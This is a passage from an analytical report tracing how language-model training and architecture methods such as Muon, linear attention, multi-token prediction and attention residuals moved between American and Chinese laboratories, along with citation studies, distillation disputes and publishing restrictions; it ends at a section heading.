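Jordan developed Muon in a public contest to train a small model of about 124 million weights as fast as possible, so it was unclear whether it would help with large ones. In February 2025 Moonshot published two changes for bigger runs, which Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* summarises. Moonshot added weight decay, which AdamW also uses, to shrink every weight slightly, because some weights otherwise grew too large in long runs. It also scaled each update according to the shape of its matrix. After Jordan's step, a typical entry in a matrix with *r* rows and *c* columns is about 1/√max(*r*, *c*), which is 0.016 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 0.008 for a 4,096 by 16,384 one. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2√max(*r*, *c*),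 which brings both to 0.2, close to the size of AdamW's updates. Developers could then keep the learning rates they had already tuned for AdamW.

Moonshot estimated that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52 percent of the compute. If compute requirements fall sixfold each year, that saving would equal a little over four months of progress. The true figure is probably lower. Stanford researchers later compared optimizers after carefully tuning each one, and found that Muon and similar methods trained models with 100 million weights 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but models with 1.2 billion weights only 1.1 times as fast.

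While preparing Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, Moonshot found another fault in Muon. In larger runs, it could drive the scores between queries and keys above 1,000, which can destabilise training. The usual fix is to normalise queries and keys, but this doesn't suit MLA, because an MLA model avoids building full keys when it generates text. Moonshot shrank the weights instead. If the highest score *S* in a head exceeds 100, the software multiplies each of the matrices that produce the queries and keys by √(100/*S*). For a score of 400, it halves both matrices, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with this version, MuonClip, and reported no sudden jumps in the loss.

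Muon then returned to American developers, who could now also draw on Moonshot's results. Arcee used it for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-weight model from January 2026. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Jordan's post and repository and Moonshot's reports on Kimi K2 and Kimi Linear. These citations alone don't show that Arcee used Moonshot's changes to Muon. Still, a company about to spend millions of dollars on one training run had good reason to care that Muon had already worked on a model with a trillion weights, which Jordan's own experiments could not have shown.

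### Linear attention

MLA makes each entry in the KV cache smaller, but the cache still grows with every token. Linear attention replaces it with a matrix *S* of fixed size, which the model updates as it reads. In the simplest form,

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ  and  *o*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

so each token adds its value to the matrix under its key, and a later token reads from the matrix with its query. SemiAnalysis derives this from standard attention by removing the step that turns scores into weights. The drawback is that the matrix only ever accumulates. Once many tokens have similar keys, their values blur together.

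DeltaNet, which researchers in Switzerland proposed in 2021, corrects an entry instead of adding to it:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ − *β*ₜ(*S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ − *v*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ

The term in brackets is the difference between the value the matrix currently returns for the key and the value it should return. If the key has length 1 and *β* is 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. If *β* is 0.5, the result is halfway between the two.

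In December 2024 Songlin Yang of MIT and two NVIDIA researchers, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh, published Gated DeltaNet. They added a forget gate *α*ₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that fades the whole matrix before each correction:

*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁(*I* − *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) + *β*ₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

With *α* at 0.99, an entry falls to 37 percent of its original strength after 100 tokens. The gate came from Mamba-2, which two researchers at American universities developed.

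Alibaba became the most prominent user of Gated DeltaNet. It adopted the method in Qwen3-Next in September 2025 and kept the design and the name in later models. Raschka counts 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 layers of ordinary attention in the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6. NVIDIA, whose researchers had helped invent the method, used Mamba-2 layers in its Nemotron 3 models instead.

Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), appeared in Kimi Linear in October 2025. It gives every dimension of the key its own forget gate, so the layer can keep some kinds of information longer than others. One dimension might keep 99 percent of its content at each token, while another keeps 99.9 percent and still holds 90 percent after 100 tokens. In K3, Moonshot also set a minimum value for the gates. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026),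 this keeps the arithmetic stable when the chip processes tokens in chunks.

K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Kimi Linear, a model with 1/58 as many weights, has the same arrangement. K3's cache grows by 27 KiB per token. If all 93 layers used MLA, it would grow by about 105 KiB per token, and a text of a million tokens would need roughly 105 GiB instead of 27. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how Moonshot borrowed again for K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replacing the 24 MLA layers with gated DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

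Other Asian developers adopted KDA before K3's release or within weeks of it. According to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Solar Open 2, from Upstage in South Korea, has three KDA layers for each layer of grouped-query attention. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines 34 KDA layers with 11 MLA layers, and an enlarged version of Ant Group's Ling 3.0 Flash has seven KDA layers for each MLA layer.

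Among the models that Raschka lists from May to November 2026, the only one from an American developer that uses KDA is the Fireworks model, which inherited it with K3's weights. Gated DeltaNet also returned to the United States through inherited weights. In November 2026, the American company Nous Research released a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, in which 48 of the 64 layers use Gated DeltaNet, a method that researchers at MIT and NVIDIA had designed two years earlier.

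KDA is also hard to call purely Chinese. Yang, the first author of the Gated DeltaNet paper, co-wrote Moonshot's Kimi Linear report. Yang and colleagues at MIT had already used separate gates for each dimension in an earlier form of linear attention. The method reached Moonshot partly through Yang, and a ban on the company's access to published papers would not have closed that route.

### Multi-token prediction

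In April 2024 researchers at Meta, some of them in Paris, trained models to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. The models have one shared body and *n* output heads, which all receive the same internal vector. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. The training software adds up the errors of all the heads. Meta's 13-billion-parameter model solved 12 percent more problems on HumanEval, a programming test, than a comparable model trained to predict only the next token. Microsoft researchers and Chinese university students had tried a related idea, ProphetNet, in 2020.

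DeepSeek-V3 used multi-token prediction eight months after Meta's paper. DeepSeek credited Meta for the inspiration but changed how the predictions depend on one another. In Meta's design, the heads work in parallel, so the head that predicts the second token doesn't know what the first one is. DeepSeek chained the predictions. To predict token *t* + 2, a small extra module takes the main model's vector for position *t* and the embedding of token *t* + 1, normalizes and joins them, and passes the result through one more transformer layer:

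*h*′ₜ = Layer( *M* [ norm(*h*ₜ) ; norm(emb(*x*ₜ₊₁)) ] )

Here *M* is a learned matrix that restores the joined vector to its usual length. V3 has one such module. DeepSeek weighted the module's error by 0.3 for most of training and by 0.1 for the rest.

After training, a developer can discard the module or use it to generate text faster through a technique called speculative decoding. The module predicts one token ahead, and the main model checks that prediction in the same pass that produces its next token. DeepSeek found that 85 to 90 percent of these predictions were correct, so each pass yielded 1.85 to 1.9 tokens on average, and V3 generated text 1.8 times as fast.

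NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super uses multi-token prediction for the same purpose, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built on it. Raschka says the predictor in a later model from the same family has shared weights. This suggests that NVIDIA followed DeepSeek's design more closely than Meta's. Parallel heads with the same weights and the same input vector would all predict the same token, so sharing weights only makes sense if each prediction feeds into the next, as in DeepSeek's chain.

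Thinking Machines Lab also included multi-token prediction in the first Inkling, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Inkling 2 Small, the first of the laboratory's second-generation models, instead has a separate five-layer draft model called DSpark. The Chinese company MiniMax had released a model with a DSpark component a few weeks earlier.

### Two older methods from China

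The tendency to treat the transformer as an American starting point overlooks one of its parts. In December 2015 four researchers at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing published the residual network. Very deep networks had been hard to train, because adding layers could make even the training error worse. The Beijing team had each layer compute a change to its input instead of a whole new output:

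*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*x*ₗ)

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a layer with nothing useful to contribute can output values near zero and pass its input on. Microsoft researchers in Beijing used these connections to train networks with up to 152 layers, and won the 2015 ImageNet competition in image recognition. The method can be counted as American by employer or Chinese by place of work. In 2017, Google's researchers put the same connection around every attention and feed-forward step of the transformer and cited the Beijing paper for it.

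Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company in Shenzhen with no foreign parent, published rotary position embeddings in April 2021. Su had described the idea earlier on a Chinese-language blog. That same month EleutherAI, a volunteer research group with roots in the United States, explained the method in English and built it into its own models. Meta's LLaMA paper credited EleutherAI's GPT-Neo for the method, though it also cited Su. The method returned to China when Alibaba and DeepSeek followed LLaMA's design. Su later joined Moonshot, where he was a main author of its work on Muon.

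Some developers are now moving away from rotary embeddings. Raschka reports that the first Inkling uses a learned bias based on the distance between tokens, and that Kimi K3 does not explicitly encode position.

### Gated attention and attention residuals in American models

Two recent Chinese changes have reached American models more quickly than MLA did. Alibaba's Qwen team published a study of gated attention in May 2025. After a head has gathered its values into an output *o*, the model multiplies each entry by a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token:

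*o*′ = *o* · sigmoid(*Wh*)

The gate lets an attention head contribute nothing when nothing in the text is relevant. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so without a gate, heads often put the surplus weight on the first token of the text. The team compared about 30 variants and found that a gate in this position improved the results and made training more stable.

American developers have widely adopted output gates. Raschka's catalogue lists them in Meta's two Muse models, Marin's base model, a small NVIDIA model and Inkling 2 Small. Adding a gate takes much less work than switching to MLA, because it needs only one extra matrix per layer and leaves the cache unchanged. It is less clear where these developers got the idea, because DeepMind in London had already used sigmoid gates on attention outputs in AlphaFold 2, its 2021 model of protein structure. Qwen mainly contributed evidence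 that the gates help in large language models, in a paper whose authors included researchers at Stanford, MIT and Edinburgh, among them Songlin Yang.

Moonshot's attention residuals revise the 2015 formula from Beijing. In a residual network, each layer receives the plain sum of everything that earlier layers have added. The sum grows with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. If 96 updates are equally large and point in unrelated directions, the total is about ten times the size of any one of them. Moonshot lets each layer choose how much weight to give to each earlier output. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, layer *l* receives

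*a*ₗ = Σᵢ *α*ₗᵢ*v*ᵢ,  with *α*ₗᵢ proportional to exp(*q*ₗ · norm(*v*ᵢ))

where *v*₀ is the token's embedding, the other *v*ᵢ are the outputs of earlier layers, and *q*ₗ is a vector that layer *l* learns in training. The weights sum to one. This is the transformer's own attention formula, applied across layers instead of across tokens. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the older connection as the special case in which every earlier output has a fixed weight of one.

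Keeping every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so Moonshot also devised a block version. It adds up the outputs within each block of layers in the old way and applies attention only to the block totals, the embedding and the current block's running total. K3 has eight blocks.

Inkling 2 Small is the American model that uses this method. Its entry in Raschka's catalogue, dated 12 November 2026, lists 594 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active, and eight blocks of six layers with attention residuals. The sizes match those in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), which appeared on 5 November and said the weights would follow the next week. 박정환 (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저*, gives the same 48 layers and the same choice of 8 experts from 384. A layer in the last block can draw on nine vectors, compared with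 up to 96 under the full method if attention and feed-forward steps are counted separately.

Moonshot's method is thus part of a leading American open model. When Thinking Machines announced the model, Artificial Analysis gave it 31 points on its Intelligence Index and expected it to be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the weights were released (*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). It is unknown how much attention residuals contribute to that score. Thinking Machines attributes the improvement over its earlier models to better work at every stage, including more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement learning run.

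A separate team has measured the method's effect in isolation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that block attention residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models of 5 to 15 billion weights. Scores rose by about three points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in both Russian and English, and by 4.9 points on grade-school mathematics in English. The team also found a way to train with the block version without storing extra intermediate values. These gains are useful for such a small change, but the team didn't test the method on models as large as Inkling 2 Small.

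### Assigning a method to a country

Any estimate of the balance between the two countries depends on the rule used to decide where a method comes from. The table applies two plausible rules to five methods used in American models.

| Method and American model | Where an early version appeared | Chinese version published before the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts in Nemotron 3 Nano | Google, United States, 2017 | DeepSeek, 2024 |
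| Muon in Trinity Large | Keller Jordan, United States, 2024 | Moonshot, 2025 |
| Multi-token prediction in Nemotron 3 Super | Meta, United States and France, 2024 | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Gated attention in Meta's Muse models | DeepMind, United Kingdom, 2021 | Alibaba and foreign co-authors, 2025 |
| Residual connections in Inkling 2 Small | Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, 2015 | Moonshot, 2026 |

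The number of methods that count as return flow from China depends on which version gets the credit. If it's the early version, three of the five methods are mainly American, and only residual connections came from China, from a laboratory that an American company owned. If it's the later version, all five count as return flow. The table can't show which country contributes more overall, because it includes only methods with a Chinese stage.

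It would be fairer to credit each laboratory with only the change it made, giving Google the sparse layer, DeepSeek the small experts and NVIDIA the latent space. This works where a developer has tested one change at a time, as the AliceAI team did with attention residuals, but less well where the changes depend on one another. Moonshot's clipping rule for Muon was useful because Muon, Jordan's optimizer, made attention scores grow and MLA, DeepSeek's attention method, ruled out the usual fix. Without them, the rule would have been much less useful, so its value can't be divided cleanly among the three developers.

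## How large the exchange is, and what travelled by other routes

The histories of single methods show that American and Chinese developers learn from each other, but not how much they exchange in total. Four studies have tried to measure the total by counting papers, citations or patents. All four find substantial links between the two countries, though three rely on data that end before DeepSeek introduced MLA in 2024. Developers also train on the outputs of each other's models, build on each other's weights and hire each other's researchers, so it is easy to credit papers with gains that came by these other routes.

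### Joint papers

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, published in January 2026, counts joint work at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. The reporter, Will Knight, used OpenAI's coding model Codex to search the author lists of all 5,290 papers from the 2025 conference for American and Chinese institutions. The search found 141 papers (2.7 percent) with authors in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 percent) the year before. The drop in share could easily be chance. Knight checked as many results as he could by hand because the model sometimes made mistakes.

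A researcher in Beijing can use a method from Google without co-writing a paper with an American, so Knight also counted how many papers used particular models and designs. The transformer featured in 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Meta's Llama models were a key element in 106 of them. Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with authors at American institutions.

WIRED gives no total for either country, so 106 against 63 doesn't establish a Chinese deficit. If Chinese institutions had contributed to 2,500 papers and American ones to 1,500, both shares would be about 4.2 percent. Chinese institutions were certainly well represented. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University was the most common author affiliation on accepted papers, ahead of Google. A paper with authors in both countries can also count on both sides. The figure for the transformer must be far too low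 as a measure of use, since Llama and Qwen are themselves transformers.

Joint papers also attract more citations than others. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, studied 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. They then compared the citations joint papers received in their first two years with those of papers that had the same year, team size and last-author institution but no co-authors from the other country.

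Chinese-led papers with American co-authors did better throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors did no better in the first decade, but did significantly better in the last five years. The pattern held when the team compared papers by the same last author, and when it excluded citations from the country that led the paper.

The matching can't control for how good the idea was. Researchers may go to the trouble of working with a partner overseas mainly on their most promising projects, in which case the collaboration did not cause all of the extra citations. But Chinese co-authors began to make a difference to American papers as Chinese research improved, which is what one would expect if the Americans were learning from them.

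### Who cites whom

Patents are better suited to showing the direction of borrowing, because inventors and examiners list the earlier patents that bear on a new one. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise AI patents. They applied it to 7.7 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2023 and 5.4 million Chinese ones granted between 2010 and 2023, and found about 877,000 and 652,000 AI patents. For each year, they calculated how readily Chinese patents cite American ones compared with Chinese ones:

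*p* = (*n*_US / *x*_US) / (*n*_CN / *x*_CN)

Here *n*_US and *n*_CN are the citations that the year's Chinese patents make to American and to Chinese patents, and *x*_US and *x*_CN are the numbers of earlier patents available to cite. Suppose the year's Chinese patents make 3,000 citations to a pool of 6 million American patents and 6,000 to a pool of 3 million Chinese ones. The rates are 0.0005 and 0.002 per patent, so *p* is 0.25, and an inventor is a quarter as likely to cite any given American patent as a Chinese one. A value of 1 would mean that nationality makes no difference. The formula for American patents swaps the two countries.

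By this measure, cross-border citation has intensified in both directions since about 2005. Chinese AI patents are more likely than Chinese non-AI patents to cite American patents, while American AI patents are less likely than American non-AI patents to cite Chinese ones. The imbalance is greatest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American knowledge than American AI inventors do on Chinese knowledge.

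Because the calculation divides by the size of the pool, *p* can rise even when Chinese inventors draw no more on American work. If the Chinese office granted another 3 million patents that nobody cited, *x*_CN would double and *p* would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The comparison between AI patents and other patents is more reliable, because both calculations use the same pools and the pool sizes cancel out.

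A larger weakness is that patents are assigned to countries by patent office rather than by the owner's home country. Canon of Japan holds more American AI patents than Google, and Samsung and Sony are also in the top ten. In China, Microsoft ranks third in patents on language processing. A Chinese patent from Tencent that cites an American patent from Canon therefore counts as Chinese reliance on the United States, and so does a Chinese patent from Microsoft that cites Microsoft's own earlier American patent.

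The patent records also provide little information about the companies in this exchange. DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear among the top ten patent holders in any field of AI that Fang and colleagues rank.

### Closer and further apart at once

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It covers about 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, along with 1.2 million other papers that cited them by 2023. It finds that the United States and China work together less than their size would predict, and that the shortfall has grown since 2000.

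To calculate what size would predict, they built 500 random networks for each year. On average, each country kept its real number of partners and its real total of foreign collaborations or citations, but the links between particular countries were random. They then expressed each real link as

*z* = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

where the expected value and the standard deviation come from the random networks. A link counts as significant if its *z* averages more than 2 over five years. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had significant collaborations with 46 countries and China with 17, but neither was on the other's list.

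In raw numbers, the United States and China have written more AI papers together and exchanged more citations than any other pair of countries since 2008. Both counts have risen steadily since the 1990s, but the expected counts rose faster because the two countries' total output grew so much.

"Interdependent" and "diverging" can both be true because the studies measure different things. Fang and colleagues compare citations across the border with domestic citations. Gallo and colleagues leave out domestic citations and compare the link between the two countries with their links to everyone else. Suppose American researchers make 1,000 citations, of which 900 go to American work, 50 to Chinese work and 50 to the rest of the world. Some years later, the figures are 700, 100 and 200. Citations to Chinese work have doubled, and have grown from one for every 18 domestic citations to one for every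 seven, which Fang and colleagues would count as growing dependence. But China's share of foreign citations has fallen from a half to a third, which Gallo and colleagues would count as growing distance.

The raw count and the comparison with domestic work are more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether useful ideas are moving between the two countries. A method is just as useful to its adopter if researchers in Canada also cited it.

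Rivalry also may not explain the whole shortfall. Gallo and colleagues find that most of the countries with the largest output are moving apart by this measure, including the biggest producers in the European Union. Perhaps large research systems tend to turn inward as they grow. They also find that Britain and Germany have moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, where Mistral is based, has moved closer to both.

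### What the counts leave out

| Study | Material | Data end in | What counts as a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlShebli and colleagues | 5.4 million AI papers | 2021 | Authors in both countries |
| Gallo and colleagues | 2 million AI papers and 1.2 million papers citing them | 2021 for AI papers, 2023 for citing papers | Shared authors, or citations in either direction |
| Fang and colleagues | 1.5 million AI patents | 2023 | A citation from one patent to another |
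| WIRED | 5,290 conference papers | 2025 | Authors in both countries, or use of a named model |

The data in the first three studies end before DeepSeek published GRPO, MLA and R1, so no American paper or patent in them could have built on that work. Patent data lag even further because offices usually take years to grant a patent. These studies therefore describe a period when Chinese researchers were mostly catching up, and their finding that China relied more on American research than America did on Chinese research may no longer hold for language models. AlShebli and colleagues warn that the rise of these models may have changed the pattern, and that their database lacks papers written in Chinese.

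Only WIRED's count is recent enough. It covers papers accepted at one conference, but DeepSeek and Moonshot described most of their methods in technical reports posted online. WIRED's published figures also track the use of Llama and Qwen, which are sets of weights, and don't show how many American papers used MLA or GRPO.

A count also gives every paper the same weight, however many people read it. Alibaba's study of gated attention, one of the most highly rated papers at NeurIPS in 2025, has American co-authors and so should be among WIRED's 141 joint papers. The total doesn't reflect its influence on American models.

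Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who studies Chinese AI, told WIRED that the two countries' AI communities are "inextricably enmeshed" and that both gain from it. The four studies support the first claim quite well but the second much less, because none of them measures how much a model improved.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, discards the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the good ones. If *x* is a question and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

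−Σₜ log *π*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *π* is the probability that the student gives to each token. This is the same loss as in pretraining, applied to text that the teacher wrote. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can also copy the probabilities it gave to the tokens it didn't choose, which teaches the student more per answer. Outsiders who use a closed model usually see only the text.

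The student model can pick up skills this way, but its developer learns almost nothing about how the teacher model works. An answer to a mathematics problem doesn't reveal what kind of attention the teacher uses or which optimizer trained it.

Distillation can be very effective. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 47 percent on the 2024 AIME after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1. But DeepSeek had access to R1's complete reasoning. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, so a competitor who distils them from outside should expect to gain less.

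In September 2026 the American government accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. An advisory from the government's cyber defence agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). The advisory said that the companies had used millions of exchanges to extract capabilities since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) reports that officials listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the targets, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice.

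Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, whose story gives no reply from the other companies. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models.

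At least one American company has disclosed distilling a Chinese model. In July 2025 NVIDIA released OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a set of reasoning models it made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. NVIDIA had permission, since DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems. The two governments are therefore partly arguing about different things, because the technique is the same in both directions but the permission differs.

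Some evidence about Chinese practice comes from Chinese documents. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concludes that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, which they then refined and scored. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents that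 solve programming problems together.

These cases are good evidence that Chinese developers use American outputs, but weaker evidence that distillation explains the strength of the leading Chinese models. Ten thousand examples is few compared with the 800,000 that DeepSeek used for R1, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the team working with Meituan described its results. Companies are also unlikely to publish their largest or most questionable efforts, so the documents can't show how much the six companies did in private.

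Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in promoting their own account. The advisory's count of exchanges doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it measures how much text the companies collected, not how much their models improved.

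A former Alibaba engineer gave Reuters a more modest explanation of why distillation appeals to companies short of chips. An American model answers a hard question once, at some expense, and the Chinese team can reuse that answer in training as often as it likes. On this account, distillation mainly saves money and computing time. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on distillation too heavily may come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

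### American products built on Chinese weights

Open-weight models now flow strongly from China to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, write that many American startups are building on Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, often citing performance and low cost. They don't name any of the startups, but there are confirmed cases.

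In February 2025, the San Francisco search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained further to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Examples from 2026 include the Fireworks model based on Kimi K3 and Nous Research's version of Qwen3.8-27B. By building on Kimi K3, Fireworks acquired several Chinese methods at once. An engineer adding these methods to an existing American model would have needed several papers, a good deal of code and a new training run.

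It is hard to say how common such products are. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that the Qwen family had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026. But that total doesn't show which countries the downloads came from, and one team may download the same model many times. American companies also have little reason to advertise that a product is built on Chinese weights. A letter that dozens of startups sent to the Trump administration in July 2026 may be a better sign of real dependence. The startups urged it to think twice before banning or strictly curbing foreign models, and to consider such limits only for the government's own use.

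These gains go mainly to companies that build applications. AFP notes that many businesses prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper, even though Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are more powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI have little use for the weights of a weaker model.

China benefited from open weights earlier, mostly through Llama. WIRED counted appearances of Llama in Chinese papers and Qwen in American ones. Both reflect the exchange of open weights, at least where the researchers trained or tested the models directly, so WIRED's figures measure the exchange of weights better than the exchange of methods.

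### Researchers who move

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that their papers left out, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Sheehan and Zhuang tested the common belief that Chinese researchers trained in America are now returning to China in large numbers.

A 2020 study covered 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, using the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Of these, 100 had studied in China as undergraduates and were working at American institutions in 2019. A follow-up found that six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. If the 100 were a random sample of such researchers, the true share who stayed would probably lie between 79 and 92 percent. The feared mass return to China therefore did not happen in this group.

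The study doesn't cover people who never came to America, and the trend among them looks different. Chinese institutions employed 11 percent of the sampled authors at NeurIPS 2019 and 28 percent at NeurIPS 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of China's best researchers now stay at home.

Ten people out of 100 may also have an outsized effect. One of the ten is Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. The United States lost a researcher but later received some of the results, such as attention residuals, because Moonshot published them.

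People who move also keep the two communities in contact. AlShebli and colleagues found that scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote 54 percent of their papers with American co-authors, compared with 3 percent for similar scientists in China who had not made that move. Scientists who had moved from China to the United States wrote 42 percent of their papers with Chinese co-authors, compared with 1 percent for similar scientists who had not. Over the following decade, the share of papers with American co-authors fell from 57 to 36 percent among those who moved to China, while those who moved to America worked slightly more with China. Part of the difference between movers and non-movers must come from who chooses to move, but the gap is so wide that moving itself almost certainly leads to collaboration, which restrictions on papers alone would not stop.

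### How much of the credit belongs to papers

Chinese laboratories learned most of what they know about building models from published papers. DeepSeek could not have learned about the transformer, the mixture of experts or eight-bit training from an American chatbot's answers, and its engineers describe where many of their methods came from. But how well the models perform also depends on data, some of which came from American models.

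Analysts who stress efficiency have a good case on the cost of training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had made real innovations, mostly in engineering efficiency, and singled out its handling of the KV cache and its use of mixture of experts. A rough calculation shows how much computation mixture of experts can save. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 12 times as many. DeepSeek still reported better scores than Llama on most tests.

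Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of weights in use. Distillation can't explain that, although text generated by American models may have helped V3's scores. The saving depends on a design that Google published in 2017 and DeepSeek improved.

Meta had access to the same papers as DeepSeek, including DeepSeek's own paper on small experts, which appeared six months before Llama 3.1. A published method is available to every laboratory, so publication alone can't explain why one laboratory gained on another. The difference between DeepSeek and Meta came from what DeepSeek's engineers did with the published methods. Papers do narrow a gap when the leading laboratory already knows what they contain, because only the follower learns something new. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their best methods, so Chinese developers must have caught up with them partly through published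 work from other laboratories and partly through their own experiments. Distillation also contributed, by an amount that outsiders can't yet measure.

Which route matters most depends on the kind of American company. Startups that build applications have probably gained more from Chinese weights than from Chinese papers. Developers that train their own open models, such as AMD, Arcee and Thinking Machines, have used published Chinese methods or the evidence in Chinese reports, and the effect on their models is real but mostly unmeasured. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can learn little from the weights or answers of Chinese models weaker than their own, so whatever they have gained from Chinese developers has most likely come from papers and from the people they hire.

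## What laboratories and governments now withhold

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish far more about how they build their leading models than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. The American companies began withholding these details, mostly for commercial reasons, before Chinese models were serious rivals. Neither government has stopped its researchers from publishing ordinary AI papers, but events in 2026 made it riskier for researchers and companies to deal with the other country.

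### Google's embargo on strategic papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company delayed papers on generative AI that it considered strategic by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher from the report who could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that the company had held back results that made Google's models look weak and others that exposed weaknesses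 in OpenAI's.

How much a six-month embargo delays other developers depends on how soon they would have found the method themselves. OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret, and its lead on the AIME lasted about four months. If Google delayed publishing a method that rivals could work out that quickly, the paper would come too late to save them any time. Other methods spread much more slowly. Mistral released its first large model with MLA 19 months after DeepSeek described the technique, so a six-month embargo on the paper might have delayed Mistral by six months at most. The embargo also applies equally to all outsiders, whether at OpenAI in San Francisco or DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

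### What the model reports leave out

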